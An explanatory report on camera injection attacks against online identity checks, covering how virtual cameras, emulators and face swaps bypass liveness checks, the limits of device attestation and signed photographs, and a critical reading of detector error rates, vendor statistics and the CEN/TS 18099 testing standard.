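# Camera injection attacks, device attestation and signed photographs as defences against synthetic media

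## What does a camera signal pass through before anyone trusts it?

A camera injection attack feeds false images into a phone or computer at a point behind the lens, so that software receives what looks like camera footage although no camera recorded it. Fraudsters use it against remote identity checks, in which a bank or government office asks people to prove their identity over the internet, usually with a photo of an identity document and a selfie or short video. The attack has become more useful as synthetic media (images and video that software generates or alters) have become convincing and cheap to produce. For the same reason, readers can no longer tell by eye whether a camera took a picture they see online.

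The people who rely on an image do not control the camera, and two kinds of defence use hardware to try to address this problem. In device attestation, a device's hardware produces a signed statement about its model, software state or keys, which a remote server can use to assess the device. In signed photography, the camera attaches a cryptographic signature to each picture, often in the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). C2PA's open standard defines a signed record of a file's origin and edits, called a manifest.

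### From a face to a decision

When a woman opens a bank account online and the bank's website asks her for a selfie, light from her face passes through the camera lens and lands on the sensor, a chip with millions of light-sensitive cells. Each cell measures only one colour because it sits behind a red, green or blue filter, usually arranged in a repeating pattern called a Bayer mosaic. The sensor outputs a grid of brightness numbers, the raw image, which does not yet look like a finished photograph.

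The image signal processor turns the sensor's readings into a picture. *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021) sets out the standard sequence: the processor evens out the brightness across the frame, fills in the two missing colours at every point from the neighbouring cells (demosaicing), then adjusts the colours for the lighting. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) adds noise removal, conversion from the camera's own colours to standard ones, and tone mapping, which compresses the scene's brightness range into what a screen can show. This legitimate processing leaves two thirds of the colour values as estimates and changes nearly every number the sensor recorded.

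This processing also makes pictures harder to sign. Nobody can view the raw sensor data, so a signature on it doesn't cover the picture people see. A signature on the finished picture does, but it will be valid even if someone tampered with the image during processing. Apple (2026) treats this as the central difficulty in its explanation of Reference Image, a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro that signs photographs. It warns that when a system signs late, an attacker can insert false pixels into the link that carries data from the sensor, or take over the operating system and alter the image before it is signed.

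That link differs by device. Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* mentions Camera Serial Interface 2 for phones and UVC, the common USB webcam protocol, for PCs. After that link, the operating system presents the camera to programs as a device that supplies video, and programs mostly accept this without checking.

A website has even less information about where its video comes from. It asks the browser for video and receives a track from a "source". *Media Capture and Streams* (2025), published by the web standards body W3C, defines a source as something that can be a physical webcam, a video file on the user's drive, a network resource or a still image, though the document goes on to cover only cameras and microphones. The browser may label the source "External USB Webcam", but the label is just text and doesn't prove anything about the hardware.

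The browser or app then sends the footage to the bank's server, or to a company that runs checks for the bank. This connection is encrypted, as NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's rules for identity services, require. Encryption stops a stranger from altering the video in transit, but it does little against an applicant who is the attacker, because the applicant owns the device that encrypts the video.

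On the server, software usually tests whether the face is genuine, then compares it with the portrait on the document. NIST allows the comparison at most one false match in 10,000 and one wrongful rejection in 100. The comparison tests only whether two faces belong to the same person, so a good enough forgery of the right face will match. NIST therefore warns in its guidelines that comparison alone does not stop injected media.

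### Where a false face gets in

*Biometric data injection attack detection* (European Committee for Standardization, 2024) builds on an international standard that identifies nine points of attack in a biometric system. *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025) labels them on a diagram of the whole path. Several involve tampering with the matching software, its score, the final decision or the stored reference face, which normally sit on the server in a remote check. Two kinds of attack begin at the other end of the path, which the applicant controls.

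A presentation attack shows a real camera a false face, such as a printed photo, a mask or a screen playing a video, and everything behind the lens works as designed. An injection attack bypasses the lens. The European specification defines it as replacing the sample the user gave at the capture device with another one before the system extracts the features it will compare. For a selfie, this can happen on the link from the sensor, in the operating system, in the browser or app, or on the way to the server. Attackers often use a virtual camera, which is software that the device treats as a camera but that supplies any video it is given.

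The usual defence against a false face is a liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. It looks for signs such as blinking, facial movement and depth (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025, *Virtual camera detection*). A printed photo does not blink, a flat picture does not change perspective as a turning head does, and a screen held up to the lens tends to leave traces in the image. Some checks passively analyse the footage, while others ask the user to do something, such as turn their head.

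These checks work well enough against screens that they have pushed attackers to other methods. Carta, who edited the European specification and runs a laboratory that tests such products, says that the best liveness systems easily detect a screen. Injected video never passes in front of a lens, so it leaves no screen to detect and loses little quality. The liveness check can then examine only the face in the footage, which may already show the blinking it tests for.

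The limit is especially clear in a variant that Kurmankhojayev and colleagues at the identity-checking company Verigram describe. An impostor sits in front of a real camera while software replaces their face with the victim's and sends the video through a virtual camera. The blinks and requested head turns come from a live person, but that person is not the victim.

Liveness checks still help against injection. NIST points out that they make an attack harder, since the forger must both get media into the channel and make it good enough to pass, but it does not consider them sufficient. Its guidelines require that a remote check accept fewer than 7% of impostors' presentation attacks in testing. The international test standard behind that figure covers only presentation attacks, so a buyer can't assume that a product that meets it has been tested against injection.

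Europe published its specification for injection tests in November 2024. The international counterpart, ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, is still a working draft. The delay matters because injection attacks are easier to scale than presentation attacks. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* cites experts who say that presentation attacks are mostly manual, whereas an attacker who has found a way to inject data can repeat it in volume.

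### Hashes, signatures and the place where trust stops

Hardware defences against injection, and against false photographs, combine a few older cryptographic tools.

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a function computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives an unrelated one. With SHA-256, a widely used function, the hash of the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. With a full stop added, it begins ef537f25. Changing one pixel in a selfie changes its hash just as completely. But a hash alone doesn't show who made the file, because anyone who alters the picture can compute a new hash for the altered version.

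A digital signature ties the hash to a key. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public one. In a toy version of RSA, a common method, the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is 7. Say the photo's hash is 4. The camera computes

4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33,

and attaches 16 as the signature. Anyone can check it with the public key: 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33, and 4 is the hash. If someone has since edited the photo and its hash is now 5, the calculation still gives 4 and the check fails. A forger could work out the private key here by splitting 33 into 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, to put that step out of reach.

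The arithmetic shows that the holder of a certain private key signed the file, but not who that holder is. Identifying the holder takes a certificate, which is a statement, signed by some authority, that a given public key belongs to a given person or product. *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) describes how Apple certifies its signing sensors. Each sensor generates its own key pair when it first starts up on the factory line and never releases the private key, and Apple certifies the public key. Someone who trusts Apple's signature can then accept the sensor's without knowing anything about that particular sensor.

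The chain of checks starts from a root of trust, a component, usually hardware, that all later checks assume is correct. When a phone starts, for instance, code fixed in the chip checks the signature on the next program before running it, and that program checks the one after. Nothing checks the code in the chip, so a flaw there undermines every later result, and the later checks can't detect it.

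Private keys also need safe storage, which a secure enclave can provide. This is a protected processor or chip area that runs code apart from the main operating system. A camera app can send the enclave a hash and get back a signature, but the enclave is designed not to release the key, even to someone with root access (full control of the operating system).

The weak point is the enclave's input, because the enclave returns a valid signature even if the app gives it the hash of a forged frame. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, therefore insist that a signing system must also protect the inputs to the enclave and the application that supplies them. They consider this fairly manageable on phones, where Android and iOS can tell whether someone has gained root access and can shield an app even from the phone's owner. PCs are much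 harder to protect because their owners have administrator access by design, and closing the gap would mean rebuilding most applications.

### Three claims that one signature seems to make

A viewer who sees that a photo has a valid signature may conclude that the file has not changed since it was signed, that a real sensor recorded it, and that the scene was what it appears to be. These are separate claims, and the signature is weaker evidence for each one than for the one before.

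Hashes and signatures show whether a file has changed, provided the key is safe. They work on any file, including one that no camera sensor produced. C2PA allows a company to sign an image that its AI model has just generated, and the signature will be valid.

A valid signature shows that an image has not changed since it was signed. It shows that the image has not changed since capture only if nothing could alter or replace it between capture and signing, which is when injection attacks happen. To show that a real sensor recorded the image, the protection therefore has to begin at the sensor, or the whole path from sensor to signature has to be secure.

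No signature can show whether the scene was what it seems. Young and colleagues write that validated provenance is "not proof that the content is true"; belief in the content depends on how far one trusts the signer. Apple's name for its first requirement, "semantic authenticity", can confuse readers because it sounds like a promise about the scene, but Apple defines it as faithfully showing what the sensor captured. Gregory more exactly credits the system with defending "the photons that crossed the sensor", which can come from a screen. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this objection soon after the launch, and Gregory notes that Apple's paper does not specify whether its fraud analysis looks for photographed screens.

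According to Digital Camera World's *Thank you, Sony! Camera Verify combats fake photos with 3D image authentication*, Sony's cameras record depth data alongside the picture as evidence that the subject was physical and three-dimensional. This is a sensible way to detect a photograph of a flat screen, but it can't detect actors, a staged room or a false caption.

The attacks on the bank differ in which of these claims they make false. When an attacker wears a mask in front of an untampered camera, the first two claims remain true but the third is false. Injected video makes the second claim false, even if the software then signs and encrypts it correctly. A photograph with no signature may still be truthful, as most photographs ever taken are.

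### What the person relying on the image can ask for

In a live identity check, a single organisation relies on the image, and it can refuse the account if the applicant doesn't meet its conditions. It can require its own app instead of a browser, demand a fresh video during the session, or ask the applicant to pass a hand in front of their face. NIST requires US identity services to look for signs that the footage comes from a genuine sensor, such as the absence of a virtual camera. It only recommends authenticating the sensor itself or using device attestation. This caution is understandable, since an organisation can demand only what its applicants' devices can supply. The experts in Biometric Update's report think cryptographic attestation in camera firmware is possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon, and many consumer cameras remain unprotected.

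A photograph published to strangers has no such session. Newspaper readers, courts and social media users may see the file years later, after several people have cropped and copied it, and they cannot ask the camera to do anything. All the evidence has to come with the file or be stored where they can look it up. An identity check is meant to establish who someone is, but a photographer may have good reason to stay anonymous. Apple counts a signature that ties a picture to a device or a person as a risk for photographers in dangerous conditions. Viewers can only respond to a suspect picture by disbelieving it, and if they come to expect signatures, they will also disbelieve honest photographers whose cameras cannot sign.

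## What are injection attacks, and how often do they happen?

A bank that checks a selfie over the internet assumes that the camera is real, that the phone is real, that the software between them is intact, and that the file on the server came from the bank's own app. Each class of injection attack makes one of these assumptions false.

Carta separates the method of an attack, which is how false images get into the system, from its instrument, which is the images themselves. The instrument may be stolen footage replayed unchanged, stolen footage that has been altered (with a face swap, for instance), or a synthetic face that belongs to no real person. The term "deepfake" therefore doesn't cover every attack. According to *The Professionalization of Fraud*, a 2026 report by Entrust, which sells identity checks, a significant share of injected material consists of genuine photos, videos and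 documents used by someone with no right to them. Software that looks for signs of AI generation won't find any in this material.

### How false images get in

A virtual camera is software that the operating system lists as if it were a physical camera. *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2024) attributes this to the operating system's inability to verify that a camera source is authentic. The attack is easiest on a PC, but 1,066 of the 2,812 attack sessions in the browser data of Kurmankhojayev and colleagues came from Android devices. The camera's name identified the software in only about a quarter of the sessions. In the rest, the name was missing or disguised.

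Some attackers get the same result with hardware, such as a capture card or signal splitter placed between a real camera and the computer. Entrust considers this less common because it takes more expertise.

An emulator is a program that imitates a phone on a computer, which developers use to test their apps. If an identity-checking app runs in an emulator instead of on a phone, it may receive stored images or video instead of a picture from a phone's camera. Emulators are also useful for bulk fraud. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) describes attackers who keep changing emulated devices so that a bank cannot tell that many applications came from one machine.

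On a real phone with a working camera, an attacker can alter the software between the camera and the app. When the app requests pictures, the attacker's code, in the app or the operating system, intercepts the request and returns other pictures. The checker has assumed that this software passes on what the camera records. Tampering with the operating system also makes the attack harder to detect, because an app usually has to rely on that same system to check whether someone has tampered with the phone.

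Finally, an attacker can replace the data on its way to the server, or skip the app's camera screen and send the server a file directly. Both attacks work because the server accepts anything in the right format as if it had come through the app's capture process.

### What the attacker gains by avoiding the lens

Holding a deepfake on a screen up to a camera leaves signs in the image the camera records. Where the screen's grid of pixels doesn't line up with the sensor's, the two can produce rippling moiré patterns. The glass may reflect the room, the edge of the screen may enter the frame, and fine detail blurs. A liveness check can look for these signs however good the deepfake is, because they come from filming a screen.

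Injection avoids these traces, but it can introduce other faults. The World Economic Forum's researchers found that injected video often had the wrong resolution or orientation, or arrived too late after a prompt such as "blink now". Those faults come from the attacker's software, which its makers can improve, whereas an attacker who holds a screen up to a camera can't avoid filming a screen.

### Experiments on liveness checks

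Carta and three colleagues presented an early study of injection attacks against remote identity checks in March 2022. They used footage from video calls and social media, and Brown (2023) writes in *Video Injection Attacks* that the team completed the attacks with relative ease, though this is not a success rate. The choice of footage matters because a recorded video call can give an attacker several minutes of the victim's face in motion.

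In a 2023 paper, a larger team that included Carta argued that injected video can challenge even state-of-the-art detectors of presentation attacks. According to Kurmankhojayev and colleagues, the paper identifies three layers of protection: detection of presentation attacks, detection of virtual cameras, and general IT security. They also note that it mentions virtual camera detection at Unissey, a French company, without explaining how the method works. Keeping the method secret may slow attackers down, but it also prevents outsiders from judging the product.

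*Seeing is Living?*, a 2022 study, tested the liveness services that large cloud companies sell, using a new framework that automated deepfake attacks. Most of the services were vulnerable, including some with defences meant for deepfakes. Both deepfakes and the services have changed a lot in the four years since.

*Deepfake Attacks on Biometric Recognition* (2024), by Vijaykumar, Purnapatra and colleagues at Clarkson University in New York State, describes a smaller-scale test on one Android phone. They gained root access to the phone and installed a camera app that could play stored video in place of the live picture. They made deepfakes by putting one person's face on another person's filmed movements, then used face recognition software to measure how far the result was from the victim's real face. One example scored 0.269, where anything below 0.5 counts as a good match. Results were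 poor when the two people had different skin tones, and the camera app could not handle anything above 720 pixels.

The team then tested a defence that shines light from the phone's screen onto the user's face. The light falls on a real face but cannot change a face in a recorded video. This worked in a dark room, and the researchers expect bright rooms and daylight to weaken it. The evidence for the defence is thin because they showed example pictures and reported no error rates. They also did not attack any commercial identity check, so the study shows that a small group can inject a convincing face into a phone, but not whether a bank would accept it.

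In October 2024, testers from iProov, a British company that sells face checks, ran a test attack on phone identity checks that were already in use. They got past both passive liveness checks and those that ask the user to do something, according to Signzy's *How Deepfake Injection Attacks Bypass Liveness Detection*. MITRE, a US research organisation, lists the exercise in its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

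Dan Borgogno and Javier Bernardo published a broader test in November 2026. They spent eight months testing eight banking and finance apps for Android and five biometric software kits, the ready-made components that companies build into such apps. Laskov (2026) reports in *Biometric authentication and how to bypass it* that all 13 were vulnerable to at least one of the bypasses the pair demonstrated. A product counted as vulnerable if a single bypass worked, so the result does not show how often an ordinary criminal would succeed.

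FaceTec, another seller of face checks, offers $40,000 to anyone who beats its product with a virtual camera or injected video, and its *Liveness Security Report* lists more than 14,000 attempts without a payout. But FaceTec runs the contest itself, and a criminal with a working bypass might earn more by using it than by reporting it. Both results can still be true, because thousands of casual attempts may fail against a product that two specialists could beat in eight months.

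### The tools on sale

Most fraudsters are not specialists and depend on tools they can buy or download. The World Economic Forum's study of these tools was led by researchers at Banco Santander and the security company Group-IB. Between July 2024 and April 2025, the researchers gathered widely discussed tools from darknet forums, Telegram channels and other social media. They assessed 17 tools for swapping faces and eight for injecting video.

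The face-swapping tools were less alarming than the study's summary suggests. Only five of the 17 could swap faces in real time, and only three of those could send the result to a virtual camera or something equivalent. Six preserved expressions well enough to look natural in motion, and two had improved blending for poor light. About 11 were for entertainment and other creative uses. The researchers did not test the tools and relied entirely on the tools' own websites and documentation. Sellers have reason to exaggerate, so the true number of capable tools may be even lower.

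Of the eight injection tools, three were free and the others cost about $10 to $3,000. Four intercepted an app's requests to the camera, three installed a virtual camera in the operating system, and one combined several techniques. Half needed root access or, on an iPhone, a jailbreak. Most responded too slowly to random prompts, and most left traces that a security check could find. They sometimes got past identity checks in a browser but generally failed against checks in an app that tests its own integrity.

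The study nevertheless concludes that even face swaps of moderate quality can deceive "certain biometric systems" when combined with injection. This is plausible, and later bypasses of real products support it, but a review based largely on advertised features can't establish it. By the study's own account, its sample was small and possibly biased, and the tools were not checked against every commercial product. Its finding that browser checks are the easier target is better supported.

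The sample is also getting old. In September 2025, a few months after the collection ended, iProov reported an injection tool for iPhones with their built-in restrictions removed (Biometric Update, *iProov warns of new deepfake injection tool for iOS*). In August 2026, *Researchers uncover Android toolkit built to fool live identity checks* (Okunytė, 2026) described a toolkit, obtained by researchers at the news site Cybernews, that makes fake photos and videos appear as live camera feeds during an identity check.

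*Injection Attacks Are Evolving* (Terekhin, 2026) reports that the toolkit can feed different images to the front and rear cameras, so that a false document and a false face seem to come from the same live session. Some providers had recommended using both cameras as an extra safeguard. The toolkit can also falsify the device's model, location and security status, and imitate the movement and timing of a real camera. Those last features fix weaknesses that made many older tools detectable.

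Terekhin is head of product at Regula, which sells identity checks, and he describes what the toolkit is designed to do. The toolkit's existence and features don't show how often people have used it to open accounts at real banks.

### Criminal cases and official counts

The best-known prosecution predates most of these tools. In 2021 prosecutors in Shanghai brought a case against two people who had bought photographs and personal data, animated the faces, and used altered phones to pass the face check on a tax authority's online system. According to Chinese press reports at the time, they issued false tax invoices worth about 500 million yuan (then about $76 million). The tax lost would have been less than the value of the invoices.

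Official statistics rarely count injection attacks separately. The OECD's *AI-Driven Financial Scams Surge in Indonesia, Over 1,300 Cases Reported* (2026) reports that Indonesia's Financial Services Authority counted 1,379 cases of financial fraud involving AI between late 2024 and mid-2026. That total covers various kinds of deepfakes and identity manipulation, so it is at best an upper bound on the injection cases that reached the regulator.

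Writers on injection attacks also cite losses from other kinds of fraud. In *Here's the newest camera hack fraudsters are using to beat facial recognition*, Wells, then chief technology officer of Jumio, which sells identity checks, mentions a victim in China who lost more than $600,000 to someone who used AI-generated video to pose as a friend. The impersonator deceived the victim and did not need to defeat a face check.

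*Weaponized AI* (2026), a report by the security company Group-IB, counts 8,065 deepfake fraud attempts between January and August 2025, 80% of them in the last four months. The average therefore rose from about 400 attempts a month to about 1,600. Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud* says they were all injection attacks on the liveness checks that a single financial institution used for loan applications. One gang could account for much of the increase, since every retry adds to the count, and the figure does not show how many loans the attackers obtained.

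### What the growth figures count

Most published figures on injection attacks are growth rates from companies that sell protection against them. Entrust's *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025) gives one, and the company's 2026 report gives two more. iProov's figures appear in its own *Industrialized AI deception drives 1,151% surge in iOS-targeted injection attacks* (2026) and in The Paypers' *iProov publishes on the extensive scale of attack trends*. The World Economic Forum repeats figures from both iProov and Jumio.

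| Company | What it counted | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| iProov, in the World Economic Forum study | Injection attacks | 2024 | 783% |
| iProov, in The Paypers | Attacks with "native virtual cameras" | 2024 | 2,665% |
| Entrust | Injection attacks | Year to September 2025 | 40% |
| Jumio, in the World Economic Forum study | Injection attacks | 2025 | 88% |
| iProov | Injection attacks on Apple's iOS devices | 2025 | 741% |
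| Entrust | Injection attacks, total number | Year to August 2026 | 224% |
| Entrust | Injection attacks, rate | Year to August 2026 | 40% |

These numbers cannot all describe the same trend. The largest belong to narrow categories, which tend to start from a small base. A company that saw ten attacks on iPhones one year and 84 the next could report growth of 740%. Companies also define the categories differently. Entrust counts emulators separately, while Carta groups them with virtual cameras as false cameras. *Beyond ‘deepfake’* (Singal, 2026) reports that the identity company Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo published a shared taxonomy of selfie fraud in September 2026 to give the industry a common language. Until sellers adopt something like it, nobody can safely add or compare their figures.

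Entrust's two figures for 2026, increases of 224% and 40%, differ because the first counts attacks and the second appears to count attacks as a share of checks. If both cover the same checks, Entrust carried out about 2.3 times as many checks as before (3.24 / 1.4), and much of the 224% increase would reflect its own growth. The 40% figure is the relevant one for a bank that wants to know whether each applicant has become riskier.

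Entrust discloses that its earlier 40% figure comes from its own customers' checks, adjusted for the mix of clients and industries, and may not mirror the wider market. The figure also doesn't show that attacks were still becoming more common. Entrust's *Is AI outsmarting you?* (2026) repeats it, but the paper's chart shows a sudden rise in late 2023 and 2024, followed by what Entrust calls "sustained stabilisation" through 2024–25. An annual average can rise even after the underlying rate has levelled off. Suppose attackers made up 3 in every 10,000 applicants for the first half of one year and 7 in the second half, an average of 5. If the rate then stayed at 7 throughout the following year, the annual average would have risen by 40%.

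That chart shows "suspected" attacks, and the same word applies to many of the figures in this field. A seller can count only what its detector flags, which includes some genuine users. An improved detector also raises the count even when the number of attacks stays the same. A product that used to catch 50 of every 100 attacks and now catches 70 will also record a 40% increase. Companies improve their detectors all the time, so this probably explains at least some of the reported growth.

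The published figures leave out the most harmful attacks because they go undetected. Wells writes that when an injection succeeds, the organisation does not realise until the account shows suspicious activity, such as an unusual transaction. A new technique that every detector missed would leave the figures unchanged, or lower them if criminals switched to it from older methods. The sellers' figures are therefore biased upwards by their commercial interest in large numbers and downwards by the failures they can't see.

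Forged and counterfeit documents are still the largest category of identity fraud in Entrust's data, although they fell from 3.1% to 2.5% in 2026. Financial services accounted for 93.5% of the deepfakes Entrust detected, and the main targets were cryptocurrency platforms and online banks. An average across all industries may therefore overstate the danger to a small library service and understate it for a cryptocurrency exchange.

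More useful statistics would include the number of checks, the number of separate attackers, and the share of accounts that passed the check but later proved fraudulent. Banks could produce these more easily than the companies that check faces for them, because banks see what happens to an account later and can trace a fraudulent one back to the selfie used to open it.

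## How well can injected video be told from a live camera?

Companies that sell identity checks can count only the attacks their detectors flag, so their figures are only as reliable as the detectors. A detector can examine the picture for signs that the face is fake or the footage is old, or it can examine the source, because software that imitates a camera may not behave exactly like a real one.

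The European specification *Biometric data injection attack detection*, usually called CEN/TS 18099, also separates defences against the attack instrument (the false images) from defences against the attack method. Searching for signs of AI misses stolen genuine footage, and examining the source doesn't detect a mask in front of a real webcam. The first working draft of ISO's own *Biometric data injection attack detection*, dated April 2025, therefore recommends both kinds of defence, so that an attacker needs convincing images and a working way to inject them.

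### Examining the picture

The simplest picture tests look for faults. The ISO draft mentions an abnormal blur around the mouth or eyes and an unexpected resolution. These tests have to be updated as the software that makes the fakes improves. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues also cite studies in which attackers evaded picture-based detectors without knowing how they worked. Buyers have no agreed way to compare such detectors. ISO has a separate project on measuring how well software detects biometric deepfakes, but it is at an early stage.

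Other tests check the response to a challenge. The system may ask the user to turn their head or read out a word. It can also challenge the camera, for instance by changing its focus and checking that the picture blurs and sharpens to match. The Clarkson team's screen-light test works similarly.

A challenge helps most when the attacker can't predict it. If the only possible sequences are "left, then right" and "right, then left", a video prepared in advance has an even chance of matching. The ISO draft suggests more than a hundred possible sequences. With 100 equally likely sequences, a prepared video has a 1% chance of matching on each attempt, but an attacker who can try 20 times has an 18% chance of at least one match (1 − 0.99²⁰). Limiting attempts therefore matters too. The draft also says the server should choose the sequence and encrypt it, because an attacker who controls the phone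 could otherwise read or change it.

Random challenges are much less effective against a live face swap, because a real person is there to follow them. According to the draft, live fakes usually have many visible defects because the attacker has no time to correct them. A user may have to pass an object in front of their face to expose these defects. This defence works only while real-time face swaps remain worse than prepared video.

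### Examining the source

Companies have used virtual camera detection for years without publishing how it works or how often it fails. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues found no detailed public study of the techniques. Their own study is valuable mainly because it gives error rates.

The method runs in a web browser. During an identity check, the web page asks the camera to change its settings several times. It records each request, what the browser reported, what the camera delivered and how long the change took. A physical camera has to adjust hardware, whereas a virtual one does everything in software, so they tend to differ in their timing and in how accurately they carry out a request.

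No single sign separates injected video from a live camera, because real cameras, drivers, browsers and operating systems also differ from one another. The researchers therefore trained machine learning models on all the responses together. They excluded the camera's name, which attackers often disguise, and the video itself. People used the video, along with other session data, only to label each session as genuine or as an attack.

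Other defences of this kind check for an emulator or root access. Device attestation is an alternative that doesn't rely on inferences from the camera's behaviour.

### The two error rates

A detector can accept an attack or reject a genuine user. Testers use a separate rate for each error:

APCER = attacks that the detector accepts as genuine ÷ all attacks

BPCER = genuine users whom the detector rejects ÷ all genuine users

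APCER stands for "attack presentation classification error rate" and BPCER for "bona fide presentation classification error rate". Both terms come from tests of presentation attacks, but researchers also use them for injection attacks.

The two rates depend on each other. A detector gives each session a score, and its operator sets the minimum score needed to pass. A higher threshold stops more attacks but also rejects more genuine users. An APCER quoted alone therefore means little, since a detector that rejected everyone would have a perfect APCER of zero.

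### What the Verigram study found

At Verigram, Kurmankhojayev and colleagues collected 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attack sessions. Some attackers fed still images or synthetic video through a virtual camera, and others swapped their faces in real time. The researchers compared two kinds of model and a combination of both, and all three performed about equally well.

The detector rejected 14.6% of genuine users (its BPCER) when set to let through 10% of attacks (its APCER). The BPCER rose to 68.3% at an APCER of 1%, and to 91.7% at 0.1%.

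Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications through its website, and attackers make 100 of them. The other 9,900 applicants are genuine.

| APCER | BPCER | Attacks accepted (of 100) | Genuine users rejected (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% | 10 | 1,445 |
| 1% | 68.3% | 1 | 6,762 |
| 0.1% | 91.7% | 0.1 | 9,078 |

At the loosest setting, the bank stops 90 attacks and rejects about 16 genuine applicants for each attack stopped. The middle setting stops nine more attacks but rejects about 5,300 more genuine applicants, or about 590 for each extra attack stopped. At the strictest setting, only 822 of the 9,900 genuine applicants get through.

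The share of attackers among the bank's applicants is an assumption, and it strongly affects how likely a flagged applicant is to be an attacker. At the loosest setting, the detector flags 1,535 applicants, of whom 90 (6%) are attackers. If attackers made only ten of the 10,000 applications, fewer than 1% of the people flagged would be attackers. If attacks were as common as in Verigram's own data, where they make up 8.6% of sessions, about 37% would be. A detector with the same two error rates can therefore look much more useful on a research dataset than at a bank where attacks are rare.

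The researchers also report that each model had an AUC above 0.9. AUC is the probability that a model will rate a randomly chosen genuine session as more genuine than a randomly chosen attack, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. A model with an AUC this high can still reject two thirds of genuine users. Most attacks in the data may be easy to recognise, which raises the AUC. But to stop 99% of attacks, a bank has to set a threshold strict enough to catch some that look very much like real cameras, and many genuine cameras then fail too.

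### How far the numbers can be trusted

The paper's discussion describes the results more favourably than its figures justify. Even at the lowest BPCER in the table, the model rejects about one genuine user in seven, yet the discussion says that it "maintained a low false positive rate" and that a company could use it for screening without much effect on users. The paper is franker about the other two settings, and calls the strictest one practically unusable for legitimate users.

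The results for the strict settings also rest on very few attacks. The researchers kept 20% of the sessions for the test, or about 562 attacks and 6,000 genuine sessions. A single missed attack would give an APCER of 0.18%, so the test cannot record a rate of 0.1%. Even with no misses, the true rate could be as high as about 0.5% at the 95% confidence level.

The 1% setting corresponds to five or six missed attacks. If the detector missed six, its true APCER could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.3%. The BPCER figures are also uncertain, even though the test included thousands of genuine users, because a few unusually convincing attacks determine the threshold. A different few could have led to many more or many fewer rejections. The steep rise in rejections is believable, but the test included too few attacks to justify reporting 68.3% and 91.7% to a decimal place.

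The model could also have partly learned to recognise Linux or Firefox instead of a virtual camera, because responses to the camera tests vary with the operating system and browser. Attacks made up 225 of the 234 Linux sessions but only about 4% of the Android sessions. In Firefox, they outnumbered genuine sessions by 512 to 408 across all operating systems. A model that relied on these differences would score well on this dataset but reject honest Linux users in practice. Separate error rates for each operating system would show whether this happened, but the paper gives only totals.

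An injected video that fooled the people who labelled the sessions would count as genuine, so the measured APCER covers only attacks they recognised.

These error rates come from one published detector running in browsers, and a good phone app may do considerably better. A web page can control and observe much less of a camera than a phone app can, which makes injection harder to detect. The researchers also say that training the same models on a larger dataset noticeably improved performance, though they give no figures.

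### One layer among several

The researchers respond to the high rejection rates mainly by arguing that nobody should use the detector alone. A company could run it at the loose setting and use a liveness check or other deepfake detection software to catch the attacks it misses.

This is a strong argument for reducing missed attacks. If a second check independently catches nine of the ten attacks that get past the detector, only one succeeds. The bank then has the security of the middle setting without the detector's 5,300 additional rejections, although the second check will add some of its own.

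It does not help the 1,445 genuine applicants whom the detector has rejected. To help them, the bank has to follow a rejection with another check, such as a video call or a visit to a branch. The harm from false rejections then depends on how many people the bank can afford to check a second time.

The calculation is also valid only if the layers fail independently. A skilled attacker is likely to have both a well-disguised camera and a good deepfake, so the attacks that get past one layer may be the most likely to get past the next. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues thought it possible for attackers to falsify the camera's responses, but judged that the effort probably outweighed the benefit. That judgement is less convincing now. The Android toolkit that Cybernews obtained in 2026 is meant to imitate the timing of a real camera, and people who buy such a tool need little of the expertise required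 to build it.

The study also covers only attacks that use virtual camera software. It leaves out attacks that replace the footage at a later point, which the researchers recommend countering with restrictions in the software and secure infrastructure.

iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* gives a much better result for a complete system. The company says that its product blocked every injection attempt during 40 days of independent testing while rejecting 1.3% of genuine users. The contrast with Verigram's 14.6% is encouraging, but the two tests measured different things. Verigram's figures describe one component's performance on recorded sessions, and iProov's describe a whole product under attack by a laboratory.

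### What CEN/TS 18099 tests

Those two results differ partly because there are two traditions of testing. Andrew Hughes, who sits on the ISO committee for injection attacks and works for FaceTec, describes them in Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*. He says biometrics specialists run large trials and calculate how likely an attack is to succeed, while security testers ask "did I get in or not?"

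CEN/TS 18099 combines the two traditions. The laboratory pairs a method of injection with a class of false images, such as deepfakes made with the same program, and the specification calls each pair an attack type. The laboratory can test the injection detector alone or the full system, including the face comparison. Genuine users also take part, so that a product can't succeed by rejecting everyone.

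When an attack works, the laboratory rates its difficulty, taking into account the time, expertise and equipment required, how much the attacker had to know about the product, and how hard it was to obtain images of the victim. According to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored post for a laboratory that sells these tests, the ratings add up to a score, which determines the level of the test. The "Substantial" level includes virtual cameras and emulators, and "High" adds attacks that alter the operating system.

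David Yambay, iBeta's assistant director, says an attack's score falls as the necessary skills or images become easier to obtain. He considers this an advantage because the method stays usable as technology improves. It also means that an attack too difficult to count against a product this year may count against it in a later test, so the date of a certificate matters.

The ISO draft, which develops the European text, requires the tester to try at least ten attack types. Getting past the product once counts as finding a vulnerability, and repeating the attack once is enough to show that it is exploitable. However, the tester ignores a successful attack rated above the level of the test. A product can't pass if its BPCER is too high, and the draft suggests 15% as an example limit.

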